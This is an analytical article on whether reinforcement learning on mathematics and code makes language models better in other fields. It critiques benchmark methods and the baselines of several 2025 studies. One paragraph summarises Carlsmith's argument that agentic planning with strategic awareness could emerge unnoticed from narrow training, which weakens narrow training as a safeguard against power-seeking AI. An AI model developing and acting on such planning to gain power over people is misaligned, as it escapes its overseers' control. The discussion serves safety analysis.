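# Measuring cross-domain transfer from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

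## What a claim of transfer says and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics, computer code and logic. It adjusts the model so that texts ending in a correct answer become more likely. Afterwards, models often score higher on tests from other fields too, such as law, medicine or general knowledge. Researchers often interpret the higher scores as evidence of transfer, that is, that the model learned something in mathematics, perhaps a general way of reasoning or planning, that also works in other fields. Whether this interpretation is right depends on how the training works and what determines a test score.

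### Training on answers that a program can check

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. In the older practice, a second model trained on human preferences, the reward model, graded each answer. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a verification function, a program that checks whether the answer is correct. The report claimed only that scores rose on targeted tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and that performance on other tasks held steady.

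In one training step, the model receives a problem and writes several answers, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The program checks every answer and gives it a reward, say 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. The company DeepSeek-AI trained its model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 answers per problem (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

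"Better" here means better than the model's other answers to the same problem. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero, turns this into a number, the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers to the problem 17 × 24, and the checking program accepts only an answer inside a box. The box is markup that sets the final answer apart from the rest of the text.

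| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 408, in a box | 1 | +1.73 |
| 398, in a box | 0 | −0.58 |
| 418, in a box | 0 | −0.58 |
| 408, stated in the text with no box | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the first answer gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73. The exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by three instead of four when computing the variance gives +1.5 for the first answer and −0.5 for the others, but the signs stay the same. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, which is why problems of middling difficulty provide most of the training signal. The full algorithm also limits how far a single step can move the model and penalises drift from a reference model.

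The answer in the last row of the table is correct but not in the required format, so training discourages it exactly as strongly as the two wrong answers. The example is invented, but DeepSeek-AI did require final answers to mathematics problems in a specified format, such as a box, so that a program could check them reliably. It also gave R1-Zero a separate, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags.

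When the reward comes only at the end, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The update therefore treats the arithmetic, the box around the final answer, the length of the text and a remark like "let me check that" alike. Over many problems, features that correlate with reward become more common, including some unrelated to mathematical skill. A changed score on a test from another field can come from any of these changes.

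### From a text to a score

A model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, also depends on how the evaluator prompts the model, samples its text, limits the text's length, extracts the answer, and marks it. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, varied most of these choices on mathematics benchmarks and found that several of them change scores by as much as the gains that papers report.

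The choice of prompt can skew a before-and-after comparison, because the prompt that suits the RL model (the model after RLVR) may put the starting model (the model before RLVR) at a disadvantage. Models tuned to follow instructions were most accurate with their own chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's turn begins and ends. Some purely pretrained models may do better with no template.

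Changing only the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, moved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Rerunning the same test with different random seeds gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on small benchmarks. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that many papers use as their main test, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hardware also had an effect, with one model's AIME score differing by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

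The token limit cuts off any response that exceeds it. A response cut off mid-calculation usually has no final answer and so scores zero, however good its reasoning.

The answer extractor then searches the finished text for the final answer. According to *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), some extractors read only the last box, some also accept a letter in the running text, and some require a line beginning with "Answer:". The marking program then compares the extracted answer with the key, and a strict comparison of characters can reject 0.5 where the key has 1/2. For code, the marking program instead runs the model's program on test cases. Evaluation software packages bundle these choices, so the package used can also affect the score. In a comparison by Hochlehnert and colleagues, one model scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one package and 17.7% with another.

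Papers also differ in how they turn many answers into one figure. Three measures come up constantly:

- pass@1 is the accuracy of one sampled answer per question.
- avg@k is the mean of that accuracy over k samples. It estimates the same quantity as pass@1, with less noise.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct.

The standard way to estimate pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Draw n samples for a question, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. Then

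pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k samples, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. With 10 samples of which 2 are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The tempting shortcut is to take the 20% accuracy and compute 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 67%. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased. The benchmark figure is the average over all questions.

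pass@k can be far above pass@1. The model in that paper, Codex, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. But pass@k assumes an oracle that picks out the correct sample, and a user who needs one answer has no oracle. So a pass@k figure and a pass@1 figure never belong in the same subtraction. avg@k and pass@1 can go together if the sampling settings match, and often they don't. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found papers that report an average over 32 or 64 samples alongside others that report pass@1 under settings of their own.

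Averaging over many runs reduces the random variation from sampling a model's answers, but not the variation from which 30 questions the test happens to contain. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks.

### The claim as a counterfactual

The usual evidence for transfer is an RL model's accuracy minus that of its starting model. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), for example, computes this difference on each benchmark and averages the differences within a domain, weighting each benchmark by the number of answers collected for it. It does this separately for domains that were in the training data and domains that were not. The result for a held-out domain, a kind of task absent from the RLVR training data, is a reported gain.

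Papers set their own conventions for how different a held-out domain must be from the training domain. *DeepSeekMath* counts two mathematics benchmarks as in-domain and every other benchmark in its comparison as out-of-domain, though those also test mathematics. Hu and colleagues separate mathematics, code, and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes law, finance and medicine. A gain on a second mathematics test and a gain on legal questions are both called transfer, but they support very different conclusions.

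A claim of transfer goes further than the subtraction, because it is about a cause. Put exactly:

transfer = the RL model's held-out score − the score the same model would get with the same answer format, length, number of samples and exposure to the test material, but without the skill it learned in the training domain

Suppose a starting model scores 40% on a law test and the RL model scores 52%, a reported gain of 12 points. If the starting model would have scored 49% with the expected answer format and the same room to write, then format and room to write account for 9 of the 12 points, and at most 3 are transfer. A reported gain can also understate transfer. If RLVR made a model worse at following the law test's instructions, its score could stay the same even though its legal reasoning had improved.

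Nobody can build the model in that definition, because nobody knows how to remove a skill without changing anything else. Researchers use stand-ins, and much of the disagreement in this field is about which stand-in is fair. The choice is hardest when the RL model writes longer responses. If it writes more because it has learned to check its work, forcing both models to the same length removes part of what the comparison is meant to detect. Equal length is the right control if the model merely rambles and benefits from a generous token limit, but a length count alone can't distinguish the two cases.

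An RL model may outscore its starting model for reasons other than transfer. It may put its answers where the extractor looks (a format gain), write longer answers, or get more samples per question. The test questions may have been in its training data (contamination). A bad prompt or a tight token limit may have made the starting model look worse than it was, or the difference may be noise. The RL model may also attempt more questions. Tu and colleagues found that, on a test of factual questions, the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 left 81. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the newly attempted questions was only modest.

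### Skill, elicitation and habit

Suppose a gain survives all of that. It can still mean different things.

The most ambitious reading is that the model has gained a new skill and now solves problems that it could not have solved before in any reasonable number of tries. A more cautious reading is elicitation, meaning that the training brought out an ability the starting model already had. There is good evidence that starting models have abilities they don't ordinarily show. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) tested models without retraining them or telling them to reason. A model that always takes the most likely token may give a wrong answer, but when the researchers followed some of its less likely alternatives, the same model worked through the problem step by step and got it right.

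pass@k offers a rough test between the two. If a starting model solves a problem in 5 of 100 attempts and the RL model in 60, pass@1 has risen twelvefold, but the solution was within reach all along. *DeepSeekMath* reports this kind of pattern: reinforcement learning improved the answer that a majority vote over many samples produced, while pass@k did not improve. That experiment used a trained reward model and tested on the domain of training, so it is only indirect evidence about RLVR and held-out tasks. Tu and colleagues also cite work pointing the other way, in which long and carefully controlled training led to solutions that sampling from the starting model did not reach. And the test breaks down on multiple-choice questions, which make up many of the held-out benchmarks. With four options, blind guessing achieves a pass@10 of 94%.

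The remaining possibility is a better habit, such as checking one's work or trying a second approach when the first gets stuck. During R1-Zero's training, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in passages where the model went back over its own steps. DeepSeek-AI had rewarded only correct answers and use of the tags. Such a habit is probably the most natural candidate for transfer, because checking is useful in law as well as in algebra. But it is hard to distinguish from elicitation, since the starting model may have been able to check its work but seldom did. The word "wait" also doesn't prove that the model checked anything, because the written reasoning need not match the computation that produced the answer.

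Accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between these readings, and on some tests it isn't evidence of reasoning at all. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search in which the steps depend on what has been found so far, and distinguishes it from memorisation and from "comprehension", which relies on learned associations. In one example question, Sammy "wanted to go to where the people were", and the association between the words is enough to pick the correct option, "populated areas". A model could improve on a whole benchmark of such questions without planning anything.

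For many purposes, eliciting an existing skill is as good as teaching a new one. A hospital or a software firm cares about what the model does on the first attempt, and has little use for an ability that appears once in twenty tries if no one can tell which try succeeded. The same is true for anyone judging what a deployed model might do. The distinction matters to someone asking whether more RLVR will keep extending what models can do, or will stop helping once it has brought out what they learned in pretraining.

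Whether planning transfers also matters for AI safety. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith is concerned with highly capable systems that also have agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people. He lists preventing these two properties as one way to control what a system can do, and notes that highly specialised systems may need them less. A developer might therefore hope to avoid broad planning by training only on narrow tasks. But he also notes that planning is so useful that it might emerge from training on a task that doesn't seem to require it, without the designers noticing. If RLVR on mathematics produces planning that works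 in unrelated fields, narrow training is a weaker safeguard than it looks, whether the planning was new or elicited. For Carlsmith, however, an agentic planner must use its plans to choose what it does, not merely write them out, and a higher score on a puzzle benchmark is not evidence that a system does this.

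## Comparing released models with the models they were trained from

The easiest way to look for transfer is to test released RL models alongside their starting models. Two research groups did this on a large scale in 2025, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Hu and colleagues found that gains mostly stay in the domain of training. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found that RL models' gains in mathematics tend to transfer to other fields. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means imitating written solutions, often got worse in those fields. Both findings depend on the starting models' scores, several of which are hard to believe.

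### From 466 models to 18

Hu and colleagues began with 466 models on Hugging Face that, as of 23 April 2025, had at least 10 likes and a description that mentioned reasoning or chain of thought. They used o4-mini to pick out the descriptions that suggested reinforcement learning and checked its choices by hand, which left 31 models. Twelve of these had disclosed training data, between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and a starting model that could already follow instructions. The researchers then added two coding models from the Absolute Zero project and, for the version published at ICLR 2026, four larger models with up to 32 billion parameters.

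They tested every pair on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in code and five in other fields. The last five are PubMedQA and MedQA (medicine), LegalBench (law), FinBench (finance) and TabFact, which asks whether a table supports a statement. Two statistics summarise each pair:

pooled difference = Σ N·R·(A_RL − A_start) / Σ N·R

odds ratio = Σ N·R·A_RL·(1 − A_start) / Σ N·R·A_start·(1 − A_RL)

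N is the number of questions in a benchmark, R is the number of times the researchers ran it, and A is a model's accuracy. The sums run over the benchmarks in a domain. An odds ratio above 1 means that the RL model did better. The two statistics can give quite different impressions, because a 10-point rise from 50% to 60% and a 1-point rise from 2% to 3% both have an odds ratio of about 1.5.

The researchers also tested whether each odds ratio differs from 1 by more than chance would explain. With so many questions, even small changes are easily significant. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a model trained on mathematics, had a statistically significant improvement of 1.67 points outside mathematics. Significance rules out luck in the sampling, but not the possibility that the answers became easier to read rather than better.

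### The averages and the spread

Across the 18 models, scores rose by an average of 2.87 points inside the training domain and fell by an average of 3.19 points outside it. Hu and colleagues cautiously conclude that the gains "generalize inconsistently" and can vanish on tasks that require a different kind of reasoning. An earlier version with 14 models gave average changes of +3.57 points inside the domain and −1.48 outside it. It also gave figures for each model, half of which are shown below.

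| Model | Trained on | Change inside domain (points) | Change outside domain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | code, mathematics | +30.03 | +46.32 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B | code | +30.12 | −23.31 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | instruction following | +7.07 | +13.22 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B | code, mathematics | +6.96 | −26.41 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | mathematics | +5.40 | +1.67 |
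| OREAL-7B | mathematics | −0.41 | +8.44 |
| Fino1-8B | finance | −3.84 | −27.89 |

(The outside figures for Skywork-o1 and OREAL-7B correct two misprints. The paper's own average comes out right only with these values.)

Six of the 14 models did better outside their training domain than inside it. Six scored lower in their training domain than their starting models, so they had no gain to transfer. Swings of 20 to 46 points in both directions make the average a poor guide to RLVR's effect on a typical model.

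The largest gain in the table also conflicts with the paper's own scores for individual benchmarks. The table lists a 46-point gain outside code and mathematics for Eurus-2-7B-PRIME. In the individual scores, the model improved on only one of the five tests in other fields, TabFact, by 3.8 points, so no weighted average of the five changes can exceed 3.8. The starting model is purely pretrained, so a change of prompt between the two sets of results might explain the mismatch.

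### How one benchmark can decide the result

Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B gained 14 points outside its training domain if each benchmark counts equally, but lost 23 points if benchmarks are weighted by number of answers. It improved on six of the nine benchmarks outside its domain, including GSM8K (from 11.4% to 80.1%) and TabFact (from 22.8% to 76.1%), but fell from 61.7% to 17.5% on LegalBench.

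Fino1-8B's pooled loss outside finance was 27.89 points, mostly because of LegalBench. The model lost 32.4 points on LegalBench, its largest loss outside finance, and 19.8 on PubMedQA, the next largest. For the pooled loss to reach 27.89, LegalBench must have at least 64% of the weight, with the other 14 benchmarks sharing the rest.

Both weightings have drawbacks. Counting answers equally reduces random noise, but it gives more weight to fields with larger datasets. Counting benchmarks equally gives 30 competition problems the same weight as thousands of legal questions. When the two methods produce averages with opposite signs, as they do here, the scores for each benchmark are more informative than any average.

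Hu and colleagues argue that skills transfer between mathematics and code because both use similar, structured reasoning. To support this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 sampled tasks and GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning, for example as planning, setting up or verifying. The mix of steps differed least between mathematics and code (a divergence of 0.18, where 0 means identical) and most between code and the knowledge-heavy fields (0.69). Planning was more prominent in mathematics and code. Their explanation is plausible, though the reasoning came from a single model outside the study.

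The pattern it is meant to explain is less certain. In the 14-model version, the three models trained only on code gained an average of 15.44 points in mathematics, more than they gained in code. Based on the scores for each benchmark, their individual gains in mathematics were about 39, 8 and −1 points. The 39-point gain was for Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, whose starting model supposedly solved only 11.4% of GSM8K, although the starting model for the smaller 3B version solved 43.4%.

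### Scores below chance

In Hu and colleagues' table, Fino1-8B scores 12.8% on PubMedQA, down from 32.6% for the model it was trained from. Their text gives these scores as 1.28% and 3.26%, but those figures have misplaced decimal points, since only the table's figures fit the pooled loss of 27.89 points. PubMedQA asks questions about medical research with the possible answers yes, no and maybe, so guessing would score about 33%. The starting model did about as well as guessing, and Fino1-8B, the RL model, did far worse.

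Ignorance alone can't explain a score far below chance. Over PubMedQA's 500 test questions, guessing gives 33.3% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and 12.8% is almost ten standard deviations lower. A model could get there by systematically choosing wrong options, but that would require some knowledge of the right ones. It is more likely that many of its responses had no answer that the extractor could read. A simple formula helps here:

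score = share of responses with a readable answer × accuracy of the readable answers

If Fino1-8B's readable answers were at least as accurate as random guesses, at most 38% of its responses (12.8 / 33.3) were readable. The loss of 19.8 points may therefore reflect a change in how the model writes rather than a loss of medical knowledge. Its score on the other medical test, MedQA, rose from 26.6% to 30.4%.

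Transfer can be hidden when many of an RL model's answers are unreadable and are counted as wrong. Suppose training raises the accuracy of the readable answers from 50% to 65%, but the share of answers that are readable drops from 90% to 40%. The score then falls 19 points, from 45% to 26%, even though the model reasons better. Something like this may have happened to Skywork-o1, which improved from 46.4% to 79.8% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, where guessing gives 50%.

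Unreadable responses from the starting model have the opposite effect and can make transfer appear where there was none. The clearest case is Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-14B, whose PubMedQA score rose from 7.6% to 63.2%, a reported gain of 55.6 points in medicine from training on code. By the same reasoning as before, at most 23% of the starting model's responses were readable. The 7B starting model from the same family scored 62.2% on the same test. If the 14B starting model would have scored at least as high with readable responses, the real gain is at most about one point.

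OREAL-7B's apparent transfer looks doubtful for the same reason. The model did not improve in mathematics, its training domain, but its score rose from 14.4% to 36.8% on PubMedQA and from 8.6% to 27.6% on TabFact. The new PubMedQA score is roughly at chance level, and the new TabFact score is still well below chance.

However, a score at or above chance can still come from a faulty measurement. Fino1-8B's starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 32.6% on PubMedQA, while a copy edited to refuse fewer requests scored 73.2% in the same study. Added medical knowledge probably doesn't explain the 40-point difference. The original may have refused to answer, or answered in a form that the extractor missed.

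On coding tests and others where guessing scores almost nothing, the check needs a different reference point, such as a related model's score or another laboratory's measurement of the same model. The starting model of Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B scored 0.5% on MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, while the starting model of the 3B version scored 67.3%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting model of Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, Hu and colleagues report 8.0% on MATH-500, and Huan and colleagues report 62.1%. The RL model scored 77.4%, a gain of 69 or 15 points depending on the baseline. Lyu cites a similar check of seven RL papers, which compared their starting scores with official ones and argued that part of the gains comes from misreading the starting models' outputs. Measuring that part would require scoring the same outputs again with a fixed extractor.

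### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models on 12 benchmarks in three groups. The first is mathematics. The second, "other reasoning", covers science, code, medical exams and questions about planning problems. The third, "non-reasoning", covers tasks such as following instructions, answering questions about a passage and spotting invented facts. To compare models, the researchers defined a Transferability Index:

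relative gain on a benchmark = (trained model's score − starting score) / starting score

index = 100 × mean relative gain in the other group / mean relative gain in mathematics

An index of 100 means the other group of tasks improved by the same proportion as mathematics, and a negative index normally means it got worse. On non-reasoning tasks, all nine SFT models had a negative index, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. On other reasoning tasks, the two kinds of model overlapped, and SimpleRL-7B, an RL model, had an index of 10.0, lower than eight of the nine SFT models.

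The index divides by the starting score, which causes trouble when that score is close to zero. Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL has an index of 104.5 on non-reasoning tasks, the highest of any model. These are the scores behind it:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Change in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.3% | 1.3% | +1.0 | +333% |
| HaluEval | 1.1% | 2.1% | +1.0 | +91% |
| MC-TACO | 38.8% | 38.3% | −0.5 | −1% |
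| IFEval | 30.7% | 28.9% | −1.8 | −6% |
| Mean | | | −0.1 | +104% |

The model's mean relative gain in mathematics is about 100% and the ratio is 104.5, excluding the two AIME tests, where a starting score of zero makes the relative gain undefined. So the model with the best transfer on this measure scored slightly lower in absolute terms than before its training. HaluEval also requires models to distinguish factual from invented content, so scores of 1% and 2% are far below chance.

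Dividing by the gain in mathematics also distorts the comparison. The SFT models S1.1-7B and OpenThinker2-7B started from the same model. On non-reasoning tasks, S1.1-7B lost 55% of its starting scores on average, and OpenThinker2-7B lost 63%. But their indices are −166.3 and −34.6, which makes S1.1-7B look about five times worse. OpenThinker2-7B improved much more in mathematics, so its larger loss is divided by a larger number.

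A more serious problem with comparing RL and SFT is that every RL model in the audit started from a purely pretrained model, while most of the SFT models started from one that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. A pretrained model does badly on tasks like IFEval, which tests instruction following, so its scores there can't fall much. SimpleRL-7B, trained by RL, went from an average of 31.8% on the non-reasoning tasks to 34.6%, while S1.1-7B, trained by SFT, went from 56.8% to 31.4%. Their indices are 11.4 and −166.3, although the two models ended up only about three points apart.

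Some of the losses after SFT probably aren't forgetting either. OpenThinker2-7B fell from 64.6% to 0.1% on HaluEval. A model that had forgotten everything would still get about half of these questions right by guessing, if it answered them. Models that imitate long written solutions may reach the output limit before they answer.

The conclusion may still be right. In the one pair in the audit with the same starting model, General-Reasoner-Qwen3-14B, the RL version had an index of 38.9 on non-reasoning tasks and the SFT version had −56.6. Huan and colleagues also trained their own models to compare the methods directly. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference to on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it wrote itself, whether or not the method is reinforcement learning. If that is right, RL models transfer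 better partly because their training disturbs less of what they could already do. Preserving those abilities would be useful, but it is different from learning a general way to reason by training on mathematics.

### Differences that better measurement would not remove

Even if the scores contained no errors, released models would be hard to compare because they differ in many ways at once. One developer may use more data, another a different algorithm, and a third a stronger starting model. If only the first model's gains transfer to other domains, any of these differences could be the cause. In the 14-model version of the study by Hu and colleagues, five models also share one starting model and three share another, so an error in either starting model's baseline score affects several results.

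The training domain is often unclear. Four of the 14 models were trained on both code and mathematics, so their results can't show which of the two helped. The study classifies Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B as trained on instruction following, but it scored 56.2% on AIME 2024, against 2.9% for its starting model. Training on instruction following alone is unlikely to explain that gain. A before-and-after comparison includes everything the developer did between the two models, including any supervised training on mathematics, and outsiders can check only what the developer disclosed.

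Choosing models by their likes also introduces bias. Developers tend to release models that did well on popular mathematics and code tests, and users tend to like them for the same reason. Some of those good results come from luck or tuning to the particular test, and hardly anyone selects models for their scores in law or medicine. This should make gains inside the training domain look larger relative to gains outside it. The bias can't be overwhelming, since six of the 14 models got worse in their own training domain. The sample also leaves out failed training runs that nobody released.

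Three of the models come close to a fair comparison. DeepScaleR, STILL-3 and Open-RS3 all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and were trained on mathematics. Their scores outside mathematics changed by +1.67, −1.33 and −0.34 points, respectively. The starting model's scores on the medical and table tests look normal, and none of the three shows the large swings seen elsewhere. These are probably the most trustworthy figures in the study, and they suggest very little transfer, positive or negative. But the starting model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained with RL. If training on mathematics teaches a general habit such as checking one's work, the starting model may already have had that habit.

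## Training on one domain and testing on others

Researchers can remove most of these differences by training the models themselves. They make several copies of one starting model, train each on a different domain with the same settings, and give them all the same tests. Differences between the copies then come from the training data or from chance. Hu and colleagues and Huan and colleagues both ran such experiments alongside their comparisons of released models, and again reached opposite conclusions.

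### Training a model that already reasons

Hu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is also the starting model for DeepScaleR, STILL-3 and Open-RS3. They trained three copies with GRPO, each for one pass through 40,000 problems. One copy trained on mathematics, one on code, and one on knowledge questions from many subjects. They had first used o3-mini to remove knowledge questions that required mathematics or code, or that needed only recall.

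Training on mathematics raised the pooled score in mathematics by 3.13 points and lowered the pooled score elsewhere by 1.81. None of the three copies improved significantly outside its own domain. These are some of the scores behind the averages:

| Benchmark | Before training | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.7% | 78.9% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
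| HumanEval (code) | 65.2% | 68.9% | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 11.2% | 10.9% | 25.3% | 10.0% |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 63.6% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0% | 44.7% | 47.2% | 41.4% |

After training on mathematics, the model improved on eight of the 12 benchmarks outside mathematics, and the unweighted average of the 12 changes is +0.5 points. Only FinBench and MedQA fell by more than 0.3 points, so the pooled loss comes from those two. But all three copies of the model got worse on both, including the one trained on knowledge questions, so the losses are unlikely to be specific to training on mathematics. The copies share their training settings. They are also compared with the same single measurement of the starting model, because the researchers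 ran each of the larger benchmarks only once. If that measurement was high by chance, every copy would appear to have got worse.

The largest changes were on tests from the training domain. Training on code lowered scores on HumanEval by 12 points and raised them on BigCodeBench by 14, although both test Python programming. Since scores within one domain can move in opposite directions, a single figure for "code" or "everything else" is not very informative.

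In a second mathematics run, Hu and colleagues trained for two passes through the data and tested the model along the way. After one pass, the model should have matched the first run, but it scored 72.6% on MATH-500, compared with 87.1% for the first run and 84.2% for the starting model. Every other checkpoint they list from the longer run also scored about 73%, as did a model trained with DAPO, another RL algorithm. Most likely something about the prompts or the marking changed between the two batches of tests. Checkpoints from the longer run can still be compared with each other, and the drop in performance outside mathematics grew slowly, from 0.31 points after 100 steps to 1.47 after 1,200.

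The researchers repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions but not to write long chains of reasoning. It gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points outside it, and the second gain was also statistically significant. Transfer depends on whether the held-out score rises, and it rose for this model but fell for the other. Hu and colleagues count the Llama result as support for their conclusion because the gains inside and outside mathematics differed by about five points for both models, but that difference doesn't measure transfer.

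Calling the Llama result transfer would be just as hasty. The small average change combines a rise on MedQA from 20.1% to 53.5% with a fall on the coding test MBPP from 56.1% to 39.5%. A model with three billion parameters can't have learned that much medicine from mathematics problems. The MedQA gain more likely comes from a change in how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

### Training a purely pretrained model

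Huan and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by RL, with GRPO. For comparison, they trained the other two to imitate a larger model's solutions to the same problems (SFT), using only solutions that reached the right answer. One SFT copy imitated solutions from the "thinking" mode of the larger model, Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length before answering in that mode, and the other imitated solutions from its ordinary mode.

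| Benchmark | Before training | RL | SFT, thinking | SFT, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% | 77.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% | 16.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% | 23.5% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 69.3% |
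| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 41.4% |

The RL copy improved on all 12 of the paper's benchmarks, while both SFT copies got worse at code, medical exams and following instructions. Huan and colleagues conclude that RL on mathematics generalises well and that SFT often doesn't. Their summary figure for the other reasoning tasks is again the Transferability Index, the ratio of relative gains. Two of the three values they print don't follow from their own scores:

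| Model | Index as printed | Recomputed from the scores | Recomputed without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |
| SFT, thinking | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| SFT, ordinary | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 |

With the corrected figures, the RL model no longer has a higher index than the SFT model that imitated long reasoning. More importantly, nearly all of the index comes from ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%. The relative gains on the other three benchmarks were 35%, 37% and 7%.

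The 55-point rise on ACPBench, the only one of these tests about planning, is weaker evidence of transfer than its size suggests, because the starting score was only 10.7%. In its published form, ACPBench asks yes-or-no questions, on which guessing scores 50%, and four-option questions, on which guessing scores 25%. If the starting model's readable answers were about as accurate as guesses, at least 57% of its responses must have been unreadable, even if every question had four options.

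The trained models' scores also suggest that the starting score is wrong. All three ended up between 65% and 69%, although they had learned very different amounts of mathematics. The copy that imitated ordinary solutions improved by only three points on AIME 2024 but did best on ACPBench. If better mathematical reasoning had caused the rise, the RL copy should have gained more than that one, but it gained less. More plausibly, each kind of training taught the model to give answers in a form the extractor could parse. The pretrained model's ability to reason about plans is unknown, so the result can't show that planning improved.

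Without ACPBench, the RL copy still gained 15 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 11 points on LiveCodeBench. These gains are large, and the starting scores look reasonable. The SFT copy that imitated long reasoning gained 13 points on GPQA-Diamond, so the improvement in science isn't specific to RL, but the two methods clearly differ on code.

According to the 2026 version of the paper, SFT does more damage than RL because on-policy training, which uses the model's own text, changes a model less. Measurements in the 2025 version fit this explanation. The researchers used KL divergence to measure how much each trained model's next-token probabilities differed from the starting model's. On IFEval prompts, the divergence was 0.019 for the RL copy and 0.283 for the SFT copy that imitated ordinary solutions. In one example, the models wrote an email resigning from a job.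 The RL copy's email had 14 tokens that ranked differently under the starting model, while an SFT copy's had 158, many of them words like "wait" and "alternatively" that aren't needed to plan a short email.

On-policy training explains why RL did little harm, but it doesn't explain the gains in science and code. The contrast with SFT may also depend on how long SFT lasted. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that scores in other domains can fall early in SFT, then recover and improve with longer training, so a short run may make SFT look worse than it is.

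### How the starting model changes the result

The two experiments' results differ less than their conclusions. Training on mathematics raised LiveCodeBench scores by 2.8 points for Hu and colleagues and by 10.9 for Huan and colleagues. Both found small changes in medicine. The results differ most on tests where the pretrained model scored very low at the start.

Hu and colleagues' main model had already learned to write long solutions that end with an answer, while Qwen3-14B-Base had not had that training. RL on mathematics can teach a pretrained model to recognize a question, work through it, and stop after answering. These skills help on almost any test, so a model that already has them has less to gain. But the two models also differ in size by a factor of nine, and the laboratories used different data and tests, so the comparison can't show whether the earlier training explains the different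 results.

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran a better test. They applied the same RL, on the same data, to two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one that was only pretrained and the Instruct version, which had already learned to follow instructions. The evaluation included two kinds of logic puzzle. In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. In knights and knaves, the solver has to work out which people always tell the truth and which always lie.

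| Training data | Zebra, pretrained | Zebra, Instruct | Knights and knaves, pretrained | Knights and knaves, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
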